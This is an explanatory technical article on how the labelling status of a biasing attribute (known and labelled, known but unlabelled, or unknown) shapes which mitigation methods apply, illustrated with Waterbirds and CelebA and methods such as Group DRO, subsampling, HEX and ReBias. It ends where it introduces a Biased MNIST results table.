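# Known, Unlabelled and Unknown Biases: How the Labelling of a Bias Source Determines Which Mitigation Method Applies

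## What does it mean for a bias to be known, unlabelled or unknown?

Bias mitigation is the branch of machine learning that tries to stop models from relying on attributes that should not affect their predictions. A classifier trained on photographs may recognise an animal by the scenery behind it, and a credit model may treat an applicant's sex as a sign of risk. An attribute that a model uses, or may use, in this way is called a biasing attribute. Models usually rely on it because it correlates with the right answer in the training data. This is a spurious correlation if it need not hold once the model is in use. The mitigation methods a developer can apply depend largely on whether anyone has identified the attribute and whether the data records it.

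### Waterbirds and the 56 images

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built an image dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds, so the target is the type of bird and the biasing attribute is the background. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

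A group is the set of examples that share one target class and one value of the biasing attribute, so two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024) lists the group sizes, and Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (*Just Train Twice*, 2021) measured how well an ordinary classifier does on new images from each group.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy on new images |
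|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

The 4,555 images in which bird and background match are bias-aligned, and the other 240 are bias-conflicting. Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting the four groups' accuracies by their shares of the training set, which gives 97.3%. The test set has half of each bird type on each background, and a plain average over its images would be about 86%.

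Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, has no reason to avoid this result. It looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \;=\; \min_f \; \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(f)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct class, $\ell$ the loss, $n_g$ the size of group $g$ and $L_g(f)$ the average loss within that group. The right-hand side is the same sum, sorted by group. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, or 1.2%. A model that misclassified only those 56 images would be 98.8% accurate on the training set, and a model that used only the background would still reach 95%.

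Worst-group accuracy brings the failure into view. With $a$ for the value of the biasing attribute and $g = (y, a)$, it is

$$\min_{g} \; \Pr\big[f(x) = y \,\mid\, g\big]$$

which for the classifier in the table is 72.6%.

Sagawa and colleagues saw standard training fail in two ways. With a strong penalty on large weights, the model could not memorise its training data. It correctly classified 97.6% of all training images but only 35.7% of the rare, worst-performing group, or 20 of 56 images. With ordinary settings, the model fitted every training image, including those 56, but its accuracy on the worst group of the test set was only 60.0%. (The 72.6% that Liu and colleagues report is probably higher because they chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy.) Low training error on the rare images is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to use the bird to classify them.

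Researchers usually pair Waterbirds with a task on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The target is hair colour (blond or not), and the biasing attribute is sex, recorded as male or female. The correlation between them occurs naturally in the data. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men (0.85% of the set). With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The test set has only 180 blond men, so each photograph changes the accuracy for that group by more than half a percentage point. Both datasets remain in use, for instance in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026).

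### Uneven performance and dependence on an attribute

Doing badly on a group and relying on an attribute are easy to confuse. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, reviewed 415 papers and found the two mixed up throughout, to the point that papers on one cite the other as their motivation. They define the two separately. Write $A$ for the attribute, $Y$ for the correct answer, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, and $d$ for any measure of performance. A model has uneven performance ("Type I bias") if, for some two values $a$ and $a'$ of the attribute,

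$$\big|\, d(\hat{Y}, Y \mid A=a) - d(\hat{Y}, Y \mid A=a') \,\big| > 0$$

and its predictions depend on the attribute ("Type II bias") if

$$\big|\, P(\hat{Y} \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y} \mid A=a') \,\big| > 0$$

A face recognition system that makes more mistakes on women shows uneven performance. A loan model that approves men more often shows dependence, which can be detected without knowing which loans were good.

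Differences in accuracy and differences in the mix of predictions can each occur without the other, as Li and colleagues showed on synthetic data. One of their classifiers gave the same mix of predictions for both values of the attribute, but was 100% accurate for one value and 65.3% accurate for the other. Another was 86.0% accurate for both values, but assigned a given class to 64.1% of the examples with one value and 35.4% of those with the other.

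The Waterbirds classifier shows both dependence on the background and uneven performance. Based on the accuracies in the table and the test-set group sizes, it labels about 42% of the pictures with a water background "waterbird" and about 17% of those with a land background, although the true share is 22% in each. Its accuracy is also about 93% on land backgrounds but 78% on water.

Even a perfect classifier fails the second definition's test if the target and attribute are correlated in the data used for the measurement. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those with a land background. The formula isolates reliance on the attribute only when the two are uncorrelated, so researchers in this area usually test on balanced data.

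### The three statuses

Li and colleagues further divide the work on dependence by what the developer knows about the attribute. An attribute is *known and labelled* if someone has identified it and each training example is labelled with its value, so that a method can use the values directly. It is *known but unlabelled* if someone has identified it but the training examples are not labelled with its value. A developer can still use what they know about how the attribute looks, for example by designing a component that responds almost only to texture. An attribute is *unknown* if nobody has identified it, and methods for this case typically try to find the bias-conflicting examples and give them more weight.

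The counts are lopsided. For dependence, Li and colleagues found 246 papers on known and labelled attributes, 8 on known but unlabelled ones and 30 on unknown ones. For uneven performance they put all 253 papers under known and labelled and none under the other two. (The totals exceed 415 because some papers address both kinds.)

Those cells are empty partly because the two problems arise differently. Dependence comes from a correlation in the training data. A model that has learned the correlation tends to fail on examples where it doesn't hold, so its mistakes give some indication of the hidden groups. Work on uneven performance developed largely around face recognition and other biometrics. Researchers there start from a named characteristic such as sex or race, and they need its value for each person in the test set to report a gap.

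The zeros also seem to result partly from how the papers were classified. In their appendix, Li and colleagues sort the papers on uneven performance by task and fairness criterion, with no heading for missing labels. *Fairness without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, by Hashimoto and colleagues, is therefore listed among papers on labelled attributes. A later paper by Lahoti and colleagues, whose title also begins "Fairness without demographics", is listed under dependence on an unknown attribute. So the zeros are weak evidence that nobody has studied uneven performance without labels.

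### Two facts behind one status

Each status depends on whether anyone has identified the attribute and which examples are labelled with its value. Treating these as separate questions allows for a situation that the three statuses leave out.

| Attribute identified? | Examples that carry its value | Status | What training can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All training examples | Known and labelled | The recorded values |
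| Yes | Validation examples only | None of its own | A check on worst-group accuracy when choosing settings |
| Yes | None | Known but unlabelled | A description of the attribute |
| No | None | Unknown | Assumptions about how biased models behave |

Identifying an attribute can mean finding that it correlates with a class or showing that the model relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026), on text classifiers, counts a class $y$ and an attribute value $a$ as spuriously correlated whenever $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$ in the training data. It treats the attributes that the trained model relies on as a subset of the correlated attributes. The correlation condition is very easy to meet, so a developer who has found a correlation still has to show that the model uses it.

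Recording the attribute also requires deciding how to code it. A watermark is either present or absent, but an attribute like background colour has no natural binary coding, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) assigns one value to a chosen colour and the other to everything else. All but one of the correction methods it compares need such labels.

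Many authors use a simpler split. In *VB-Mitigator*, a software framework for comparing mitigation methods on images, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) divide twelve methods into five that are "bias label aware" and seven that are "bias label unaware". A developer can see from this split whether a method needs attribute labels for training, which are often the most expensive requirement, but not whether anybody has to know what the bias is. FLAC, one of the seven, uses a bias-capturing model, an auxiliary model trained to represent the biasing attribute, so the developer must know what that attribute is. For unknown biases, Sarridis and colleagues list a variant, FLAC-B, which uses an ordinary biased classifier instead. Their summary of methods gives FLAC and FLAC-B a single entry, although the two require quite different knowledge.

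### Cases on the boundaries

The term "unaware" also covers Liu and colleagues' Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one model and then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. JTT uses no attribute labels in training, but it does use them in the validation set, the held-out examples on which developers choose settings and decide when to stop. With settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, JTT reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 81.1% on that of CelebA. With settings chosen by average accuracy, which needs no attribute labels, those figures fell to 62.5% and 40.6%.

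Li and colleagues classify JTT as a method for unknown attributes. But Liu and colleagues, who proposed JTT, write that the practitioner must still be aware of the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly. By the definitions above, the attribute is therefore known but labelled in only part of the data.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates three settings: attribute labels are available in training and validation, in validation only, or in neither. Its results also suggest that validation labels matter less than the JTT figures imply. Choosing hyperparameters by worst-*class* accuracy, which requires no attribute labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average across the methods compared. Without any attribute labels, though, JTT reached only 71.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for standard training. Results tables now often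 list access to attribute labels in training and in validation separately, as in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Partly labelled training data also falls between known and unlabelled, as in *SpurCon* (2026), where an expert labels a few images and the rest receive estimated labels.

A dataset may record a proxy for the biasing attribute instead of the attribute itself. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group. They replaced the recorded sex with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for standard training under the same strong penalty. The imperfect label kept most of the benefit here, but lipstick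 follows recorded sex unusually closely in celebrity photographs, and a looser proxy could do much worse.

The boundary between unlabelled and unknown is even less clear, because it depends on who is supposed to know about the bias. Of the 30 papers that Li and colleagues count as dealing with unknown attributes, three concern sensitive characteristics, and two of those have "without demographics" in their titles. A developer can usually name sex or race as a concern in advance, even if demographic data are missing. Such an attribute is known but unlabelled for the developer, although a method given no information about it has to treat it as unknown.

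Similarly, when researchers test a discovery method on a familiar benchmark, they already know the bias, even though they withhold it from the method. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a framework for finding unanticipated associations, received Waterbirds images without bird or background labels and extracted words such as "water", "ocean" and "trees" at high frequency. Researchers reading these words already knew that the background was a source of bias. Someone with a new dataset would have only the list of frequent words and would have to judge which of them, if any, named a bias.

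## What can be done when every training example carries the attribute label?

When every training example has a recorded value for the biasing attribute, a developer can sort the examples into groups before training and count them to see how strong the spurious correlation is. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports these counts for four common benchmarks. In one, MultiNLI, a model must decide whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Contradictions make up 76.1% of the pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", and 30.0% of the other pairs.

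The label also lets the developer track the loss for each group during training. If the held-out data carry the label too, the developer can compare the mix of predictions across attribute values, which is the test for dependence that Li and colleagues define.

### Reweighting and subsampling

The simplest remedy gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. With $N$ training examples and four groups, the weight is

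$$w_g = \frac{N}{4\,n_g}$$

so every group has the same total weight, $N/4$. Subsampling reaches the same balance by deletion. On Waterbirds the developer keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and a random 56 images from each of the other groups, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

| Group | Training images | Weight per image | Share kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 1.6% |
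| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 30.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 5.3% |

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that subsampling works better than reweighting for models large enough to fit every training example. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with the reweighted loss. The narrowest had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while wide networks that fitted the whole training set had more than 60%. A wide network trained on a subsample of only 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Earlier work on imbalanced data had found reweighting at least as good as subsampling, as one might expect of a method that uses all the data.

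The weights stop working because a model that fits every example has almost no loss left to reweight. Multiplying zero by 21.4 changes nothing. For logistic regression on data that a linear boundary can separate, the trained model approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, whatever the weights are. This is also the model with the smallest norm among those that fit the data with a given margin, and a small norm favours memorising few examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a linear setting in which the spurious feature is much less noisy than the genuine one. They prove that, with high probability, some model $w_{\text{spu}}$ that ignores the genuine feature and every model $w_{\text{core}}$ that ignores the spurious one satisfy

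$$\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of bias-conflicting examples, $n$ the number of all examples, $\sigma^2$ the size of the noise that the model can use for memorising, and the $\gamma$ are constants. By analogy, a Waterbirds model that relies on the background has to memorise 240 images. One that relies on the bird has to memorise some fraction of all 4,795, and if that fraction is above 5%, the background is the cheaper choice. After subsampling, relying on the background would mean memorising 112 images out of 224, so most of the saving is gone.

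*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a second reason to discard data. It proves that cutting all groups to the same size can improve the worst-group error of a support vector machine (a maximum-margin classifier) when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

Reweighting can still work in a large network if something stops the network from fitting every training example. When Idrissi and colleagues limited the comparison to models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with reweighting and 1.5 with subsampling across their four datasets. They also note that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. If a developer applies the weights by drawing each group equally often, one pass of 4,795 draws includes each waterbird on land about 21 times but only about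 29% of the landbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it was the fastest method they tested.

### Group DRO

Inverse-frequency weights equalise the groups' influence on training, but some groups are harder to learn than others of the same weight. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training according to each group's current loss. Sagawa and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, state the objective as

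$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \max_{q \in \Delta} \; \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Delta$ is the set of all lists of non-negative group weights $q$ that sum to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight sits on the largest term. The right-hand version is easier to optimise, since the weights can change gradually. Each training step has three parts:

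1. Draw a group $g$ at random, draw an example $(x, y)$ from it, and compute the loss $\ell$ on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell)$, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Update the model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta\, \ell$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the model change. Suppose one group has a steady loss of 1.0 and another 0.1, with $\eta_q = 0.1$. After 50 updates to each, the first group's weight has grown 90-fold relative to the second's. In practice, the model improves on the heavily weighted group, that group's loss falls, and the weights settle. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version adds less than 5% to the running time of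 ordinary training.

Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting. If a model has zero loss on every training example, its worst-group loss is also zero, so there is nothing left to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compared default settings with two ways of stopping the model from fitting every training example perfectly. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Training settings | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, Group DRO |
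|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. On its own, regularisation lowers worst-group accuracy, since standard training still favours the large groups. Combined with Group DRO, it raises worst-group accuracy a great deal, and average accuracy was at most about three points below that of standard training under the same settings. On MultiNLI a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did, and worst-group accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for standard training.

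Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$, the adjustment was too large, and the model did worse on the larger groups.

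Fixed weights cannot always replace the updates in Group DRO. If the loss is convex in the parameters, some set of fixed weights gives the Group DRO solution, but finding them requires solving the same problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example with two data points in which Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

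On MultiNLI, inverse-frequency weights gave 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, slightly below standard training. Idrissi and colleagues also found Group DRO well ahead on this dataset. They suggest that the correlation is too mild for full balancing to help, since only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word. On the other three datasets they found no statistically significant difference between Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling, so Group DRO is not always worth the extra tuning.

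### Heads, logits and features

Instead of changing how much each example counts, a developer can use the label to change the model or the loss. In domain-independent training, as Sarridis and colleagues describe it, the network has one set of shared features and a separate classification head $f_a$ for each attribute value $a$. Each example trains only the head that matches its own value:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_{a_i}(x_i), y_i\big)$$

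On Waterbirds, the land head is trained only on images with land backgrounds, so the background does not help it tell the birds apart. But those images contain 62 landbirds for every waterbird, so the head can still do well by nearly always predicting "landbird". The method also needs the attribute at prediction time to choose a head, unless the developer combines the heads, for instance by adding their scores.

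Bias-balanced logits deal with that class imbalance directly. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. During training, the method adds an offset to each score based on how common the class is for that attribute value:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell\big(f(x) + p(a),\, y\big), \qquad p_y(a) = \log P(Y = y \mid A = a)$$

On land backgrounds the offset is −4.15 for "waterbird" and −0.02 for "landbird". To classify a waterbird on land correctly during training, the network's own score for "waterbird" must exceed its score for "landbird" by more than 4.1. This pushes the network to rely on features of the bird, since the offset already accounts for what the background predicts. The developer drops the offset after training, so the model needs no attribute label in use.

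A further family of methods tries to remove the attribute from the model's internal features $Z$. In the adversarial version, a second classifier $d$ learns to predict the attribute from the features, while the feature extractor $h$ learns to make it fail:

$$\min_{h,\,f}\; \max_{d}\; \Big[\, L_Y(f \circ h) \;-\; \lambda\, L_A(d \circ h) \,\Big]$$

$L_Y$ is the loss on the target, $L_A$ is the second classifier's loss on the attribute, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The lowest possible value of $L_A$ is $H(A \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the features are known. Raising $H(A \mid Z)$ lowers the mutual information $I(Z; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid Z)$, which other methods estimate and penalise directly. These methods aim to reduce the features' dependence on the attribute, whereas Group DRO aims to reduce uneven performance across groups.

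Removing all information about the attribute from the features is usually the wrong goal when the target and the attribute are correlated in the training data. In the Waterbirds training set, the background carries 0.83 bits of information, and 0.54 of them can be inferred from the type of bird alone. Features that identified every bird correctly and contained nothing else would therefore still incur most of the penalty for attribute information. Developers can avoid this by balancing the groups first or by applying the penalty within each class.

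P-ClArC, one of the methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, has the same difficulty. It uses attribute labels to find the direction in feature space along which the attribute varies, then removes that direction from every example. The study estimates the direction from examples of a single class, because a direction estimated across classes would mix the attribute with the target. Even then, the method damages predictions unless the attribute and the genuine features lie in nearly perpendicular directions.

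All of these methods break down without the label, but at different steps.

| Method | Step that fails without the label | Label needed in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Computing group sizes and looking up each example's weight | No |
| Subsampling | Choosing which examples to drop | No |
| Group DRO | Assigning each loss to a group, and so updating the group weights | No |
| Separate heads | Choosing which head an example trains | Yes, unless the heads are combined |
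| Bias-balanced logits | Computing and looking up the offset | No |
| Adversarial or mutual-information penalty | Training the second classifier, or estimating the information | No |

Some methods fill the gap with an estimate. FLAC, for instance, penalises mutual information using a bias-capturing model in place of the labels.

### What the labels cost

The effort of labelling varies widely between datasets. Sagawa and colleagues already had the Waterbirds labels because they chose the backgrounds themselves, and a search for four negation words labels all of MultiNLI. Most image collections allow neither method, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* concludes that manual annotation is often infeasible.

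The categories may also fit the data badly. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use a census dataset with race coded as White, Black or Other. The 2,300 people coded as "Other" are split into just two training groups, one for each income class. Group DRO can protect the average within each group, but not any particular population inside it. Errors in the target label can also put examples in the wrong groups. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, report that three landbird species in Waterbirds are labelled "waterbird". Correcting these labels raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%, a larger change than many new methods achieve.

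Small groups are easy to overfit, and some have far fewer than 56 examples. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) divides lung scans by sex and diagnosis, which leaves five training scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma. A model trained with most of the weight on those five scans can easily memorise them. The smallest groups also limit the theoretical guarantee for Group DRO in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), however large the other groups are.

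Every additional attribute makes the groups smaller. Two classes and $k$ binary attributes give $2^{k+1}$ groups, which is 4 for one attribute, 64 for five and 2,048 for ten. Split into 2,048 groups, the Waterbirds training set would have about two images in each. With 17 attributes, there would be more groups than training photographs in CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues' bound on Group DRO's optimisation error in the convex case also grows slightly faster than the number of groups, so keeping the same bound with twice as many groups takes more than four times as many steps.

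Merging attributes reduces the number of groups. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, records eight attributes for the identities a comment mentions. Combined with the toxicity label, these would make 512 groups. Researchers commonly merge them into a single attribute, whether the comment mentions any of the eight identities, and train Group DRO on the resulting four groups. But a model can then do badly on comments about one religion without this showing in any group's loss.

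Groups can also overlap, with one group for each pairing of a class with a value of one attribute. That gives $4k$ groups, but it no longer protects combinations of attributes. An example that belongs to several groups would count several times, so *STaR-DRO* (2026) divides each example's contribution to a group by the number of groups the example belongs to.

### Group DRO since 2025

Plain Group DRO protects against a change in the proportions of the groups. It assumes that each group will look the same in use as in training, which is hard to defend for a group of 56 images. The main change in recent work is to relax this assumption. Jo and colleagues do so by enlarging the ambiguity set, the set of possible future distributions over which the method takes the worst case:

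$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_g q_g Q_g \;:\; q \in \Delta,\;\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \varepsilon_g \Big\}, \qquad \varepsilon_g = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

$P_g$ is the training distribution of group $g$, and $Q_g$ is a shifted version of it. A limit on the Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$ between them, called the radius, restricts how far any example's features in the network's last hidden layer may move. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the method reduces to ordinary Group DRO. The radius is larger for smaller groups, so waterbirds on land may shift about eight times as far as landbirds on land. In training, the algorithm moves each example's features in the direction that increases the loss, up to the radius, and then updates the group weights and the model as before.

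To test this, Jo and colleagues changed the makeup of the rarest group between training and testing. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, but all of those in the test set did. The new method reached 72.1% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 59.8% for Group DRO. In Waterbirds, where the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing, the gain was only two points (91.7% to 93.7%). On the original datasets, it was about one point or less. The extra protection seems to matter mainly when a rare group changes, and the CelebA test was designed to produce such a change.

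Konti and colleagues use a similar idea but perturb the inputs instead of the features. They trained models to predict income from census data in which all levels of education were equally common, and tested them on the natural mix. Worst-group accuracy was 56.1% for Group DRO and 61.3% for their method, though their result varied by about six points between runs. A robust method that allowed for shifts but did not use the group labels reached 2.9%, compared with 8.2% for standard training.

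*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes GC-DRO, an earlier method from 2021 that adds weights for individual examples within each group. It is meant for cases where the recorded groups do not fully capture the spurious correlation. These weights only change how much each training example counts, whereas a Wasserstein set also includes examples slightly different from any in the training data.

Other recent work tries to keep the group weights stable. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* reports that on small datasets, with a large step size, the weights can collapse onto a single hard group. It adds a penalty for moving away from equal weights, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $u$ for equal weights and $\tau$ for the strength of the penalty, an objective of this kind and its solution are

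$$\max_{q \in \Delta} \; \sum_g q_g L_g - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, u) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_g = \frac{\exp(L_g/\tau)}{\sum_{h} \exp(L_h/\tau)}$$

A very large $\tau$ gives every group the same weight, as in inverse-frequency reweighting, and a very small one gives plain Group DRO. *STaR-DRO* reduces noise in another way, by basing the weights on a moving average of each group's loss instead of its loss on the latest batch. Averaging matters most for rare groups, which may have one example or none in a batch.

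Researchers have also broadened the definition of a group. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a group consists of patients who had the same combination of medical tests, so the groups differ in which variables their data contain. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by how often the language model currently solves them instead of by fixed labels, so a problem can change groups as the model improves. These difficulty-based groups need no annotation, but difficulty may be unrelated to a biasing attribute.

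## What can be done when the bias is known but no example is labelled?

A developer who suspects that a bird classifier relies on the background, but has no background labels, cannot count the examples in each group or compute a loss for each group. They can still describe the attribute, which lets them build an auxiliary model that responds to little besides the background, randomise the background in the training data, or choose a tool that predicts its value.

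It is difficult to build an auxiliary model that captures only the biasing attribute. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) state two conditions for a family of such models. At least one model must predict the biasing attribute well ("recall"), and for any fixed value of that attribute, no model's output may depend on the features that define the class ("precision"). A background detector that also responds to webbed feet fails the precision condition, and a method that trains the main model to differ from this detector also discourages it from using webbed feet.

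### HEX: projecting out texture

Nobody can list all textures, but texture is easy to measure. HEX, which Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, introduced, starts from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a texture measure from the 1970s. For an image $A$ and a chosen direction, each entry counts how often a pixel of brightness $k$ has a neighbour of brightness $l$:

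$$G_{k,l} = \sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[A_{i,j}=k]\;\mathbf{1}[A_{i+1,j}=l]$$

With 16 levels of brightness, this turns an image of any size into 256 numbers. They show how often dark pixels sit next to light ones but not where, so they describe fur or gravel much better than the outline of an animal. HEX uses a trainable version of the matrix and processes each batch in four steps:

1. The main network computes features from the images, and the texture module computes texture features.
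2. A shared final layer computes class scores from both sets of features ($F_A$), from the texture features alone ($F_G$) and from the main features alone ($F_P$).
3. A linear regression predicts $F_A$ from $F_G$, and HEX keeps only what the regression leaves unexplained:

$$F_L = \big(I - F_G (F_G^\top F_G)^{-1} F_G^\top\big)\, F_A$$

4. The loss on $F_L$ updates the networks. After training, the model predicts from $F_P$.

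The regression residual is orthogonal to the texture scores $F_G$, so features that only reproduce those scores do not help the main network. Subtracting $F_G$ from $F_A$ would not guarantee this, because the difference could still correlate with $F_G$. The matrix inverse requires each batch to contain more images than there are classes.

Wang and colleagues tested HEX on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 70.2% with HEX and 67.0% for the same network without it. Another method, which used the style labels and three networks, reached 70.3%.

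HEX relies on the texture module capturing only texture. In a test on four collections of digit images, a classifier using the module's features identified the collection 73.8% of the time (chance is 25%) and the digit 16.1% of the time (chance is 10%). The module therefore captures a little information about the digit, which HEX projects out along with the texture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary digits, but defend the method by its benchmark results. They also warn that the texture module can learn nothing relevant, in which case HEX reduces to standard training.

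HEX also depends on an accurate description of the bias. Bahng and colleagues applied it to digits whose bias was background colour, which HEX's grey-level matrix captures poorly. Average accuracy on balanced test data was 18.0%, compared with 51.2% for standard training. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to HEX, penalises a network when the local features in its early layers can predict the class. This covers colour as well as texture, but it penalises predictive local features whether or not they reflect a bias.

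### ReBias: independence from a restricted network

Bahng and colleagues' method, ReBias, replaces the texture formula with an auxiliary network $g$ that can learn little besides texture. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. On natural images, $g$ has a receptive field 43 pixels wide, too small to take in the shape of most objects, while the main network $f$ has one 435 pixels wide. For video, where the bias is the scene, $g$ processes frames without combining them over time, so it cannot use motion.

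ReBias then makes the features of $f$ statistically independent of those of $g$. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is high when the pairs of images that one network treats as similar are also similar for the other. With the kernel that ReBias uses, the true value is zero only if the two sets of features are independent. The full objective is

$$\min_f \Big\{ L(f) + \lambda \max_g \big( \mathrm{HSIC}(f,g) - \lambda_g L(g) \big) \Big\}$$

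where $L$ is the classification loss. Training alternates between two updates. The first trains $g$ to classify the images from texture while staying as close to $f$ as it can. The second trains $f$ to classify them while moving away from $g$.

On a nine-class subset of ImageNet photographs, ReBias raised ordinary accuracy from 90.8% to 91.9%. Accuracy averaged over combinations of class and texture, which gives unusual combinations more weight, rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. On videos of mime artists, who perform actions without the usual props or scenery, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 22.4%.

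Texture is often useful evidence, so a small-receptive-field network cannot meet the precision condition. Bahng and colleagues reply that the auxiliary networks need not be perfect, because independence is only a penalty added to the classification loss. If classifying the images requires some texture, $f$ can still use it, with a higher penalty. The balance between classification and independence depends on $\lambda$, and the rise in ordinary accuracy suggests that the penalty removed little useful information on these photographs.

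Bahng and colleagues also built Biased MNIST, in which each handwritten digit appears on its own background colour with probability $\rho$. In the test set, colour and digit are unrelated. Chakraborty and Das (2021) reran this experiment with the original code in *RC2020 Report*. *FLAC* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) gives a third set of figures. The table shows percentage accuracy on balanced test images.

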